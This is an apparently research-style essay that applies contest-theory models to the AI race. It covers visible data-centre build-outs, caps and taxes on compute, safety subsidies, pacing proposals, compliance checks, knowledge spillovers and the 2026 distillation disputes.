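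Some developers avoid the grid queue by generating power on site from natural gas. But turbines are also scarce, and Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* reported that manufacturers were scheduling many new orders for 2028 to 2030. The largest sites still go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To build that quickly, a developer must order the power equipment early or find a way around the shortage.

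Rivals can observe much of the data center construction. Epoch AI tracks it through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. So by the time a laboratory decides how much effort to put into research, it has a fair idea of how much compute its rivals will have.

### Solving the contest backwards

In Arbatskaya and Mialon's 2012 model of this sequence, two players simultaneously choose their long-run efforts, observe each other's choices, and then simultaneously choose their short-run efforts. The two kinds of effort are complements. According to the paper's abstract, total spending is always lower than when the players choose both kinds at once.

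The derivation below applies the idea to AI with the Cobb-Douglas formula. Let K be compute, which the developers choose first, and L be research labour, which they choose second:

p1/p2 = (K1/K2)^α × (L1/L2)^β

In the second stage, the chips are already in place, so the developers compete in a one-stage contest in labour. Each spends β × p1 × p2 × V on labour, an amount that is largest when the race is even. With a prize of $100 billion, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each developer spends $10 billion if they have equal compute. If one has four times as much compute as the other, both the leader and the follower cut their spending to $8.5 billion.

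That is a mild response to a fourfold lead. If both exponents were doubled, making the contest much more decisive, the fall would be from $20 billion to $10.7 billion. The effect can be stronger still when rivals can watch each other continuously until a deadline. *To Fight or to Give Up* finds that effort is high when two players are tied but collapses quickly once one takes the lead.

In the first stage, each developer takes these later savings into account. For the favourite, more compute makes the race less even, so it saves on labour later. For the underdog, more compute makes the race closer and the labour bill larger. Their spending on compute is therefore

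Developer 1: α × p1 × p2 × V × (1 + β × (p1 − p2))

Developer 2: α × p1 × p2 × V × (1 − β × (p1 − p2))

If the developers chose both inputs at once, the final bracket would be missing from each formula. The table uses the same prize and exponents and assumes Developer 2 pays three times as much for compute. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Both inputs chosen at once | Compute chosen first and visible |
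|---|---|---|
| Developer 1's chance of winning | 66% | 70% |
| Compute spending, Developer 1 | 13.5 | 14.6 |
| Compute spending, Developer 2 | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| Labour spending, each developer | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Total spending | 44.9 | 41.9 |
| Expected net gain, Developer 1 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| Expected net gain, Developer 2 | 11.6 | 10.9 |

Visibility increases Developer 1's compute lead from threefold to about 4.2-fold. The developers' total spending is 2 × (α + β) × p1 × p2 × V in both versions, because the two brackets cancel when their spending is added up. Visibility lowers this total only by making the race less even, which reduces p1 × p2.

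### Does visibility always reduce spending?

If the rivals are identical, p1 − p2 is zero and both brackets equal 1, so each developer spends $25 billion whether or not it can see the other's data centres. This symmetric outcome is the only pure-strategy equilibrium if β is at most 1. In this version of the model, visible commitments therefore never raise total spending, and they lower it only when the rivals are unequal.

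This is weaker than "always lower". The benchmark does not explain the difference, because *Dynamic Multiactivity Contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) uses the same one, in which rivals cannot observe first-stage efforts and so in effect choose everything at once. The abstract's claim always holds for players of unequal strength, but it holds for identical players only if "lower" means "no higher". For AI, the safer conclusion is that the saving depends on one developer having an advantage.

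Arbatskaya and Konishi (2021), in *Dynamic Team Contests with Complementary Efforts*, study Cobb-Douglas contests between teams whose members act at different times. If the two teams follow the same schedule, the outcome is the same as in a one-stage contest. The likely reason is that a team member who moves early does not bear the burden of a teammate's later effort, so the saving on labour doesn't affect the early decision. A cloud company that builds data centres for a separately owned laboratory might be in a similar position.

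Identical rivals can spend less if the contest is decisive enough. *Contests with Investment* (Münster, 2006) models two identical players who first invest to lower their costs and then enter an all-pay auction, in which the higher bidder wins for certain. If neither can see the other's investment, their combined spending equals the value of the prize on average. If each can see the other's, there may be an equilibrium in which only one invests.

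Suppose the prize is $100 billion and an investment of e billion dollars divides a player's bidding cost by 1 + e/25. In one equilibrium of Münster's model, one player invests $25 billion, which halves its cost, and the other invests nothing. Each spends another $25 billion on bids, on average, so the total is $75 billion instead of $100 billion. The investor wins three quarters of the time. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which the players randomise their investments and, on average, again spend as much as the prize is worth.

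The order of moves can also reverse the effect of visibility. In *Optimal sequential contests*, Hinnosaar (2018) finds that disclosing earlier efforts to later players increases total effort when there are three or more identical players. Each player chooses its effort once, and early players exert more effort to discourage later ones. Five players who move one after another exert more total effort than 24 who move at once. In the model of long-run and short-run inputs, by contrast, both rivals act in each stage, so neither can discourage the other before the other has chosen its long-run input.

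### When a build-out discourages a rival

An announcement lets a developer commit before its rival does. The rival's response depends on which of them is ahead. The next table applies the two-stage model to a developer that commits to 1 percent more compute while its rival is still deciding how much to buy. The favourite and underdog are those from the previous example.

| Who announces | Change in the rival's compute |
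|---|---|
| The favourite | −0.57% |
| One of two equal developers | −0.14% |
| The underdog | +0.13% |

A large build-out by the favourite discourages its rival, while one by the underdog makes the favourite build more. This agrees with a 1987 result by the economist Avinash Dixit. As Münster summarises it, a favourite that moves first commits more effort than it would if both moved at once, and an underdog that moves first commits less.

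Moving first gains a developer little when its rival is equally strong. In the example with equal prices, the first mover would raise its compute spending from $15 billion to $18.5 billion, and its rival would cut its own from $15 billion to $14.5 billion. The first mover's chance of winning would rise to 54 percent, but its expected net gain would only rise from $25 billion to $25.2 billion. Its rival's expected net gain would fall by about $3 billion.

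A weaker developer may do better to keep its early building secret from rivals. Arbatskaya and Konishi (2025), in *Disclosing Effort in Dynamic Team Contests with Effort Complementarity*, find that a weaker team gains from disclosing its early efforts to its own later members but not to the rival team. The stronger team prefers to tell everyone or no one. Satellite images make a large data centre hard to hide, but a developer that rents capacity at many sites could still conceal its total.

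### Rivals that build anyway

Announcing a compute build-up does little to discourage a rival that can still add compute afterwards. In a 2005 model by Huseyin Yildirim, which Münster also describes, players see each other's initial efforts and can then add to their own. The outcome in which the favourite moves first can still occur in equilibrium, but the one in which the underdog moves first cannot.

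AI developers seem to be matching their rivals' investments more than retreating from them. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, a four-year, $500 billion project with a target of 10 gigawatts by 2029. In March 2026, Elon Musk announced Terafab, a chip-making project with an initial investment of $55 billion. Quartz (2026) reported that five gigawatt-scale data centres were due in 2026, each run by a different company. The announcements could still have discouraged some investment, because the expected prize also grew and rivals might have built even more without them.

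Fear of coming second can also outweigh the usual reason to wait. Irreversible investments with uncertain payoffs are normally worth delaying, because a firm may learn that it should not make them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this value of waiting shrinks when the winner of a race gains a large advantage. A firm might then respond to a rival's build-out by bringing its own forward.

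Laboratory experiments suggest that people are harder to discourage than the theory predicts. In *Contests with sequential moves*, Nelson and Ryvkin (2024) had 333 participants compete in groups of three for a 240-point prize. When one player invested first and the other two then responded, the first player invested 89 points on average, almost exactly the predicted 90, but the others invested 71 each instead of 45. When all three moved in turn, the last invested 80 points, twice the prediction.

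Total investment in the experiment fell as the number of stages rose, from 255 points when everyone moved at once to 206 when all moved in turn, whereas the theory predicted a rise from 160 to 189. Early movers learned to invest less because later movers fought back. The players had only one kind of effort and small sums at stake, so the experiment provides little evidence about the saving on labour in the two-stage model. But it casts doubt on the idea that a large early investment will deter competitors.

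### Announcements that rivals don't believe

A planned site is a weaker commitment than a finished one. webhosting.today's *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026* (2026) argues that many sites will open late because electrical equipment is scarce, and that a campus announced in 2025 needed transformer orders in 2023 or 2024. A rival that sees only an even chance of the extra chips arriving in time should cut back by roughly half as much as it would if it were certain they would. A transformer order or a completed substation is therefore better evidence than a press release.

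Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $440 billion for 10 gigawatts. Stargate's $500 billion budget is roughly in line with its 10-gigawatt target, but this comparison doesn't show whether the money or the electricity will arrive by 2029.

About $30 billion of the $44 billion goes to computing hardware, which a developer can order late, rent out or resell. Developers also build in phases. Ruble (2016) shows that a firm might prefer this because the first phase establishes its position, and it can drop the rest if conditions change. A rival should therefore treat only the first phase as committed.

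An announcement can still matter if it reveals how strong a developer is. *Signalling in Research Contests* (Netzer and Wiermann, 2005) models an established player who does not know how much a newcomer values the prize, but sees the newcomer's first-round effort before the second round. That effort is informative only if newcomers who value the prize differently would choose different levels of effort. Similarly, if weak developers can announce as many gigawatts as strong ones, rivals learn nothing from the announcement.

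In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model rival firms that share a risk of disaster and see each other's internal capabilities only after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it harder for both to hold back. Monitoring data centres would only partly solve this problem, because it shows how much compute a developer has but not what its researchers have done with it.

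### If researchers can replace chips

A build-out can discourage a rival that is able to hire researchers instead of buying chips, unless the rival is short of compute. The table uses the CES contest with r = 1, equal weights and a prize of $80 billion. Chips are fixed and visible before the developers choose how much to spend on staff. With one unit of compute each, both would spend $10 billion on staff at every σ.

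| σ | Rival's staff spending if the leader has 10 units and the rival has 1 | Rival's chance of winning | Rival's staff spending if the leader has 1 unit and the rival has 0.1 | Rival's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $4.2 billion | 17% | $16.3 billion | 41% |
| 1 | $7.3 billion | 24% | $7.3 billion | 24% |
| 0.5 | $8.6 billion | 27% | $2.8 billion | 16% |

In both cases, the leader has ten times its rival's compute. If the leader got this advantage by building more, the rival is most discouraged when chips and staff are substitutes, because the leader's extra chips are useful even without more staff. When they are complements, the leader needs many more researchers to use its chips, and the rival keeps most of its own staff. If the gap exists because the rival has too few chips, the rival is instead most discouraged when the inputs are complements, and gives up most of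 its research effort. With substitutes, it spends 63 percent more on staff than it would in an even race.

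## What happens when one input is capped, taxed or subsidised

Rivals that keep matching each other's data centres could all save money by agreeing to build less. Arbatskaya and Mialon analyse a simple form of this agreement, a common cap so low that both rivals reach it and spend almost nothing on the capped input.

When a cap binds both rivals, they use the same amount of the capped input, so it no longer affects their odds of winning. The decisiveness of the contest falls by the input's exponent, which reduces spending. But any advantage one rival had in that input also disappears, which can make the contest more or less even. Rivals spend more in an even contest, so this second effect can work against the first.

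In the earlier three-input example, the prize is worth 100, and Developer 1 pays half as much as Developer 2 for compute but 1.5 times as much for talent. The table shows the effect of a tight cap on compute.

| | No cap | Compute tightly capped for both |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Developer 1's chance of winning | 56% | 46% |
| Spending by each developer | 29.5 | 14.9 |
| Rent dissipation | 59% | 30% |
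| Net gain, Developer 1 | 26.8 | 31.1 |
| Net gain, Developer 2 | 14.2 | 39.1 |

Developer 1 loses its advantage and becomes the underdog, but it still gains from the cap because it saves almost 15 on compute.

A cap raises spending on the other inputs if and only if it makes the contest more even. The cap in the example does make the contest more even, but each developer's spending on talent rises only from 9.8 to 9.9. If Developer 1 instead had to pay three times its rival's price for talent, its advantage in compute would almost exactly offset that handicap. A cap on compute would then make the contest less even, and each developer's spending on talent would fall from 10.0 to 9.5.

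A cap on an input usually reduces total spending, but it can increase it if the input has a small exponent and one side has a large advantage in it. In the example, a cap on data would increase total spending if Developer 1 paid less than about a 26th of its rival's price for data, perhaps because its products generate the data as a by-product.

### When both sides gain

Arbatskaya and Mialon show that both rivals prefer the cap if they are similar enough in the capped input. In the example, with the other prices unchanged, both developers gain from the cap as long as Developer 1's compute price is between 0.39 and 2.3 times Developer 2's. If Developer 1 paid only a third of Developer 2's price, its expected payoff would be 34 without the cap and 31 with it, so it would refuse the cap.

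Rivals can also fail to agree on a cap because they value the prize differently. If the prize is worth 150 to Developer 1 and 100 to Developer 2, the cap lowers Developer 1's expected net gain from 62 to 56 and raises Developer 2's from 6 to 33. Developer 2 could pay Developer 1 to accept the cap and still gain, but such a payment would be hard to arrange between rival governments.

These gains go to the developers and exclude any effect on customers who would have benefited from the research or on people it would have endangered.

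### The temptation to break the agreement

Even when both rivals gain from an agreed cap, each may want to exceed it. Arbatskaya and Mialon's condition for this depends on how much it costs a developer to buy all the compute the cap allows. In the example, a developer wants to break the agreement if the price of compute multiplied by the cap is below 14.9. The two developers pay 1 and 2 per unit, so both would want to break a cap of one unit. Without a cap they would buy 14.8 and 7.4 units, so a developer would want to break almost any cap low enough to restrict it.

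The next table shows the net gains when the cap is one unit. If only one developer cheats, the other keeps to its original plans.

| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 30.1 | 37.1 |
| Only Developer 1 cheats | 52.3 | 5.5 |
| Only Developer 2 cheats | 7.7 | 50.7 |
| Both cheat | 26.8 | 14.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by cheating whatever the other does.

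Inspections can change this if they catch cheating early enough for the rival to respond. Suppose discovery ends the agreement and returns both sides to the uncapped contest. Developer 2 then complies if the chance of discovery is at least 37 percent, but Developer 1 complies only if that chance is at least 87 percent. Developer 1 is harder to deter because it gains little from the agreement.

### Substitutes and complements under a cap

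In the Cobb-Douglas model, a cap on compute hardly changes spending on talent. The CES contest gives very different results when σ is not 1. The table assumes two equal developers, r = 1, equal weights and a prize of $80 billion. Without a cap, whatever the value of σ, each developer would spend $10 billion on compute and $10 billion on staff, and expect a net gain of $20 billion. The cap limits each developer to a tenth of that compute.

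| σ | Staff spending by each | Net gain of each | Research effort, compared with no cap | Return on the first dollar of secret compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | $19.0 billion | $20.0 billion | 100% | $1.00 |
| 2.5 | $16.9 billion | $22.1 billion | 70% | $3.10 |
| 1 | $10.0 billion | $29.0 billion | 32% | $10.00 |
| 0.5 | $4.0 billion | $35.0 billion | 16% | $16.00 |
| 0.25 | $2.1 billion | $36.9 billion | 12% | $17.90 |
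| 0 (fixed proportions) | $1.0 billion | $38.0 billion | 10% | $10.00, with matching staff |

A cap on compute barely slows research if compute and talent are good substitutes, because developers compete by hiring instead, which also means the cap saves them little. If the two are complements, the cap makes extra staff less useful too, and research slows almost in proportion to compute. But a secret data centre is then worth far more than it costs, so a cap that slows research this much also gives developers a strong incentive to cheat.

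Complementarity also makes the stronger developer more willing to accept a cap on compute. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and one developer pays a third of its rival's price for compute. At σ = 2.5, it expects a net gain of 34 without a cap and 25 with a cap close to zero, so it would refuse the cap. It would also refuse at σ = 1, where the cap would reduce its expected gain from 40 to 37.5. At σ = 0.5, it would accept, because the cap would raise its expected gain from 42 to nearly 50. Neither side could then do much with its researchers, and both would save most of their budgets.

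### Taxes and subsidies

A uniform tax works differently from a cap, because only relative prices matter in the Cobb-Douglas model. If a tax doubles the price of compute in the three-input example, half of the 14.8 that each developer spends on compute becomes tax. The treasury collects 14.8 in total, and neither developer's net gain changes. A uniform subsidy pays for more compute but doesn't increase the developers' net gains.

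If the inputs have equal weights and developers can buy both freely, doubling the price of compute lowers research effort by 23 percent at σ = 2.5, 29 percent at σ = 1 and 32 percent at σ = 0.25. These effects vary less with σ than those of a cap because developers can still buy compute when they need it badly.

A progressive tax also saves developers money. If a developer's total payment for compute, including tax, rises with the square of the amount it uses, 1 percent more compute costs 2 percent more. The developer therefore spends half as much on compute as it otherwise would. Two equal developers with the example's exponents would each spend 7.5 instead of 15.

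A tax harms a developer much more when only that developer pays it. If the price of compute doubled only for Developer 1, its chance of winning would fall to 46 percent, the same as under the common cap, but its net gain would fall to 16.

### When compute also pays for safety

A limit on compute might also reduce work on AI safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model rivals that divide their compute between performance and safety. Relative performance determines who wins, and a disaster removes the prize and harms everyone.

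Let M be the compute a developer uses for performance and S the compute it uses for safety. With new letters for some of the paper's symbols, the model has two production functions:

performance P = B × M^b

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × S^a / P^t

The exponents a and b measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, while A and B are productivity factors. The exponent t measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. It can be negative if better systems are also safer.

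If a developer doubles both uses of compute, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(a − t × b), so scaling up both uses makes disaster more likely when t is greater than a/b. Jensen and colleagues find that, when the rivals are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if this condition holds.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5, a developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and a rise in the price of compute leads it to halve the compute it uses for both safety and performance. If t is 1.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 91.5 percent. If t is 0.5, the chance falls to 88 percent, because the lost safety work increases the risk more than the lower performance reduces it.

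Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as one wishes, provided that developers lose something in a disaster. Once its rivals can hardly compete, the subsidised developer can put its cheap compute into safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, because the developer first uses it to improve performance. The result for large subsidies also assumes that better performance matters only because it helps a developer win. A developer that also earned more from a better system would have a reason to keep improving it.

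If one developer is more productive and the trade-off between performance and safety is strong, subsidising that developer is better than subsidising its less productive rival, but offering no subsidy may be best. Subsidising the developer that worries more about disaster can also backfire, because its less worried rival may cut safety work to keep up.

Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model numerically for many parameter values, but did not prove them. They use compute as the only input partly for simplicity and partly because developers can expand it faster than their staff after a price change. Leaving out staff matters if safety research depends more on people than performance research does. As a rough extension, suppose staff numbers stay fixed and the exponent on compute is 0.1 for safety but 0.5 for performance. A higher compute price would then improve safety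 whenever t was above 0.2, rather than only when t was above 1. A policy that also reduced safety staff would lose some of that benefit.

### What recent proposals would limit

Proposals for slowing AI development differ in which compute they restrict. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

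In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose letting companies keep their chips but capping research that improves AI capabilities at 15 percent of their compute. An unrestricted company in their example uses 64 percent for this research. In a CES contest with equal weights at the original mix and a fixed staff, this cut would lower research effort by 44 percent at σ = 2.5, 52 percent at σ = 1 and 71 percent at σ = 0.25. The cap also covers compute that runs AI researchers, so a company could not replace lost experiments with more AI labour. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover.

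Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest minimum shares of compute for other uses, such as 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results companies would publish. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard cap on total research compute with a progressive tax on use below that cap and a separate cap on individual training runs. It argues that blunter measures, such as taxes on AI output and bans on new data centres, have significant downsides.

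Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, replies that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could game them fairly easily. Leicht would combine them with limits on the speed of progress itself and safety tests that a company must pass before continuing.

### Substitution towards algorithms

A fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. At an assumed 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, then after three years the same chips could reach the capability of that run in just over two months. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of progress from threefold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, one year of progress would cut the time to about a month.

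If an agreement limited only compute, developers could continue to make progress by improving their algorithms. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict both compute and research that makes general AI systems more capable.

A compute limit would slow algorithmic research too, but perhaps not by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 techniques behind two leading open models and finds that a limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. A quarter needed almost no computation in total, though some required many chips for short tests. These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. The compute used by the other techniques has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed limit would exclude more of them over time.

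Counting techniques also gives minor and major ones equal weight. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that methods that work without much compute can have the same effect as up to 3.5 times as much compute, but that the most valuable advances depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute budgets, rather than a steady flow of new ideas, may explain most measured algorithmic progress. If so, developers under a lasting compute cap could not match past rates of progress. The evidence supports using a cap to slow research, but not relying on a cap alone to stop it.

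### Limits that bind only one side

American export controls restrict only one side, and so would a domestic limit without an international agreement. In the three-input example, if the one-unit cap applied only to Developer 1, its chance of winning would fall from 56 to 24 percent and its net gain from 26.8 to 11.8. Its rival's net gain would rise from 14.2 to 54.8.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but proposes legal limits on the speed of development. Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic limit would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models and methods to copy. If so, catching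 up would take longer than Scher and colleagues estimate.

Another approach is to raise the rival's costs at the same time. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders's summary of a bill that would halt data-centre construction and ban exports of advanced American chips to countries without similar protections. The export ban would give other governments a reason to adopt limits if they still depended on those chips.

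A mild limit on only one competitor may reduce its chance of winning only slightly. According to *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. In Gan's calibration, a six-week delay would lower a competitor's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

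### Checking that rivals comply

Most AI chips are in a few large data centres, so a limit on training is relatively easy to monitor. Barnett warns that smuggling, secret military sites and methods that spread one training run across many small sites could change this. Governments that expect a limit may also stockpile chips. In the contest model, a stockpile lets a government cheat as soon as the limit begins, without new purchases that inspectors could notice.

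Monitoring must also start before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few, and that states could not prove to each other that they had deleted every copy.

Limits on particular uses of compute pose a different problem, because inspectors have to judge what a computation is for. A company might label capabilities research as safety work or use outside computing power. Larsen and Dean believe that strong auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of total compute, a company limited to 15 percent could use 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than allowed. With an exponent of 0.6, that would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. They propose reports every two weeks, which might expose large violations before those violations decide the contest.

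Research restrictions would require checks on people as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and suggest interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections. These checks would become less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

An agreement also has to specify when its limits end. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear which conditions should decide this. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring several years of demonstrated success in aligning AI systems with human intentions, along with strong controls on misuse. A fixed end date would give each rival a reason to prepare chips and research plans for that day, and the contest could resume with more compute than before.

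## How leaked and copied knowledge weakens a lead

Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China. Their argument depends on Chinese companies learning a lot from American ones. In the models so far, each developer benefits only from the research it pays for, so they leave out such learning. A spillover is knowledge produced by one rival that raises another's effective effort without payment. Spillovers matter most for algorithms, because the developer that discovered a method can still use it after a rival copies it.

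### Two models of a leak

Suppose two developers have themselves produced stocks of algorithmic knowledge A1 and A2 and are otherwise equal. Without spillovers, the first developer's odds of winning would be (A1/A2)^0.5. The parameter β measures how much knowledge leaks. Both models below add spillovers to the Cobb-Douglas contest only as an illustration, and the value of 0.2 for β is not an estimate.

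In the first model, each developer's usable knowledge is a weighted geometric average of the two stocks, with weight β on the rival's. Developer 1 can use A1^(1−β) × A2^β and Developer 2 can use A2^(1−β) × A1^β. The ratio of the two is (A1/A2)^(1−2β), so spillovers multiply the effective decisiveness of algorithms by 1 − 2β. At β = 0.2, decisiveness falls from 0.5 to 0.3. At β = 0.5, both developers can use the same knowledge, so algorithms no longer affect the odds.

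Averaging pulls the leader's usable knowledge below what it discovered itself, which may seem strange. But the odds would be the same if the leader kept all its knowledge and only the follower learned, with a weight of 2β on the leader's stock of knowledge.

In the second model, each developer adds a fraction β of its rival's knowledge to its own, so Developer 1 can use A1 + βA2 and Developer 2 can use A2 + βA1. However far ahead Developer 1 gets, it cannot have more than 1/β times as much usable knowledge as Developer 2, which is 5 times as much when β = 0.2. The square root of 5 is about 2.24, so in that case a lead in algorithms alone cannot raise Developer 1's chance of winning above 2.24/3.24, or about 69 percent.

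| Lead in algorithms | No spillovers | First model, β = 0.2 | Second model, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 59% | 55% | 56% |
| 10-fold | 76% | 67% | 65% |
| 100-fold | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The two models give nearly the same results for leads of up to tenfold. With a hundredfold lead, 1 percent more knowledge improves the leader's odds by 0.3 percent in the first model, but by only 0.02 percent in the second.

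Neither model includes time, but in practice β is probably close to zero for a method that a laboratory discovered last week and close to one for a method that everybody has used for years. A leader's advantage then consists mostly of recent discoveries, and the leader has to keep making them to stay ahead.

### How leaks change spending

Suppose the prize is $100 billion, compute has an exponent of 0.6, and knowledge is proportional to spending on algorithmic research. The table shows what two equal developers do, with amounts in billions of dollars per developer.

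| | No spillovers | First model, β = 0.2 | Second model, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic research | 12.5 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Compute | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Compute's share of spending | 55% | 67% | 64% |
| Usable knowledge, compared with no spillovers | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Expected net gain | 22.5 | 27.5 | 26.7 |

When research leaks, each developer does less of it because part of the benefit goes to its rival. Compute does not leak, so spending on it stays the same and makes up a larger share of the budget. Both developers are better off because each still wins half the time and spends less.

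A developer with better researchers has more to lose from spillovers. If Developer 1 gets four times as much knowledge per dollar as its rival, spillovers in the first model lower its expected net gain from $42 billion to $39 billion and raise its rival's from $9 billion to $18 billion. Each developer also spends more on compute because the race is closer, $14.4 billion instead of $13.3 billion.

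In 1984, the economist Michael Spence modeled the second kind of spillover among firms that do research to lower their costs. Spillovers weaken each firm's incentive to do research, but they also reduce what an industry must spend to reach a given level of knowledge. In the table, the developers in the second model likewise cut research by a third but lose only a fifth of their usable knowledge.

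In 1988, Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin showed that if spillovers are large enough, two firms that coordinate their research do more of it than two that compete. That result does not carry over to a contest for a fixed prize. Two equal developers that coordinated would do no research, because raising their effort equally would not change either one's chance of winning.

In 2012, Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries solved a general class of two-player contests with spillovers, in which the player with the higher effort wins and each player's effort also directly changes the other's payoff. Their model does not include a stock of knowledge that both players can use, so the formulas above are not special cases of it.

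### Learning takes research of one's own

In both models, the follower receives the leader's knowledge without doing anything. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that this is unrealistic, because a firm's own research also builds its absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise and use outside knowledge. Spillovers can therefore give a firm a reason to do more research.

Suppose a leader has 10 units of knowledge and a follower has 1. If a fifth of the leader's knowledge leaks automatically, the follower can use 3 units, and doubling its own research raises that to 4. Suppose instead that 40 percent of the leader's knowledge is available, but the follower absorbs only a share A2/(A2 + 1) of it, where A2 is the follower's own knowledge. The follower again starts with 3 units, but doubling its research raises the total to about 4.7. If it did no research, it would learn nothing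 from the leader, and the leader's advantage would have no upper limit.

In AI, absorbing a method also takes compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a laboratory that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with them, while the rival moved further ahead. Companies that are behind still use most of their research compute for experiments, as the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai showed, so copying has not freed them from having to find out what works. A shortage of chips therefore slows both a follower's own research and its use of methods developed elsewhere.

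### Publication, staff moves, open weights and theft

Published research is the easiest to copy, and even a partial description can be enough. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, although public information was limited. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed with their own within months, some using several times less training compute. A release can help rivals even if the developer explains nothing, because they learn that an approach works and is worth a large effort.

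Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, and they move both to and from the leading companies. Some have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, which has much less compute, but many academics have moved to the richest companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, roughly a twofold gap after adjusting for living costs. If pay decides where researchers go, hiring probably brings more knowledge to the leaders than to the followers.

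Open weights let anyone study and adapt a finished model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that Chinese and American developers adopted each other's open models at similar rates just after release, but that adoption levelled off sooner in the United States. American patents hardly ever mention Chinese models, but researchers at American companies use them, so patents probably understate the flow of knowledge from China. For example, Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines trained the base version of its model Inkling independently, then used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning it on example answers.

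The second spillover model suggests why companies that are behind might be more willing to publish. With a tenfold lead, an algorithm exponent of 0.5 and β = 0.2 in both directions, the leader wins 65 percent of the time. If the follower published everything, the leader's chance would rise only to 66 percent, but if the leader published everything, it would fall to 49 percent. A follower that publishes therefore loses little and, as Chinese laboratories have found, gains outside help improving its models.

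Someone who stole a model's weights would gain its capabilities at once. They would learn less about how to build the next model, because the weights do not include the training methods or the failed experiments. The frequency of such theft is unknown, since thieves and victims both have little reason to disclose it.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) combines these channels in one formula. If each channel delivers an adequate substitute for a leader's model at a random time, with a constant rate, the combined rate is their sum. Suppose that independent research succeeds at a rate of one per year and that distillation and theft each succeed at half that rate. The average wait for a substitute is then six months, and stopping distillation would lengthen it to only eight. The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, but a follower that loses one may put more effort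 into the others.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, has caused the most open conflict. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Google and OpenAI also complained of similar campaigns that February, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

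By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories. The table gives the counts that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
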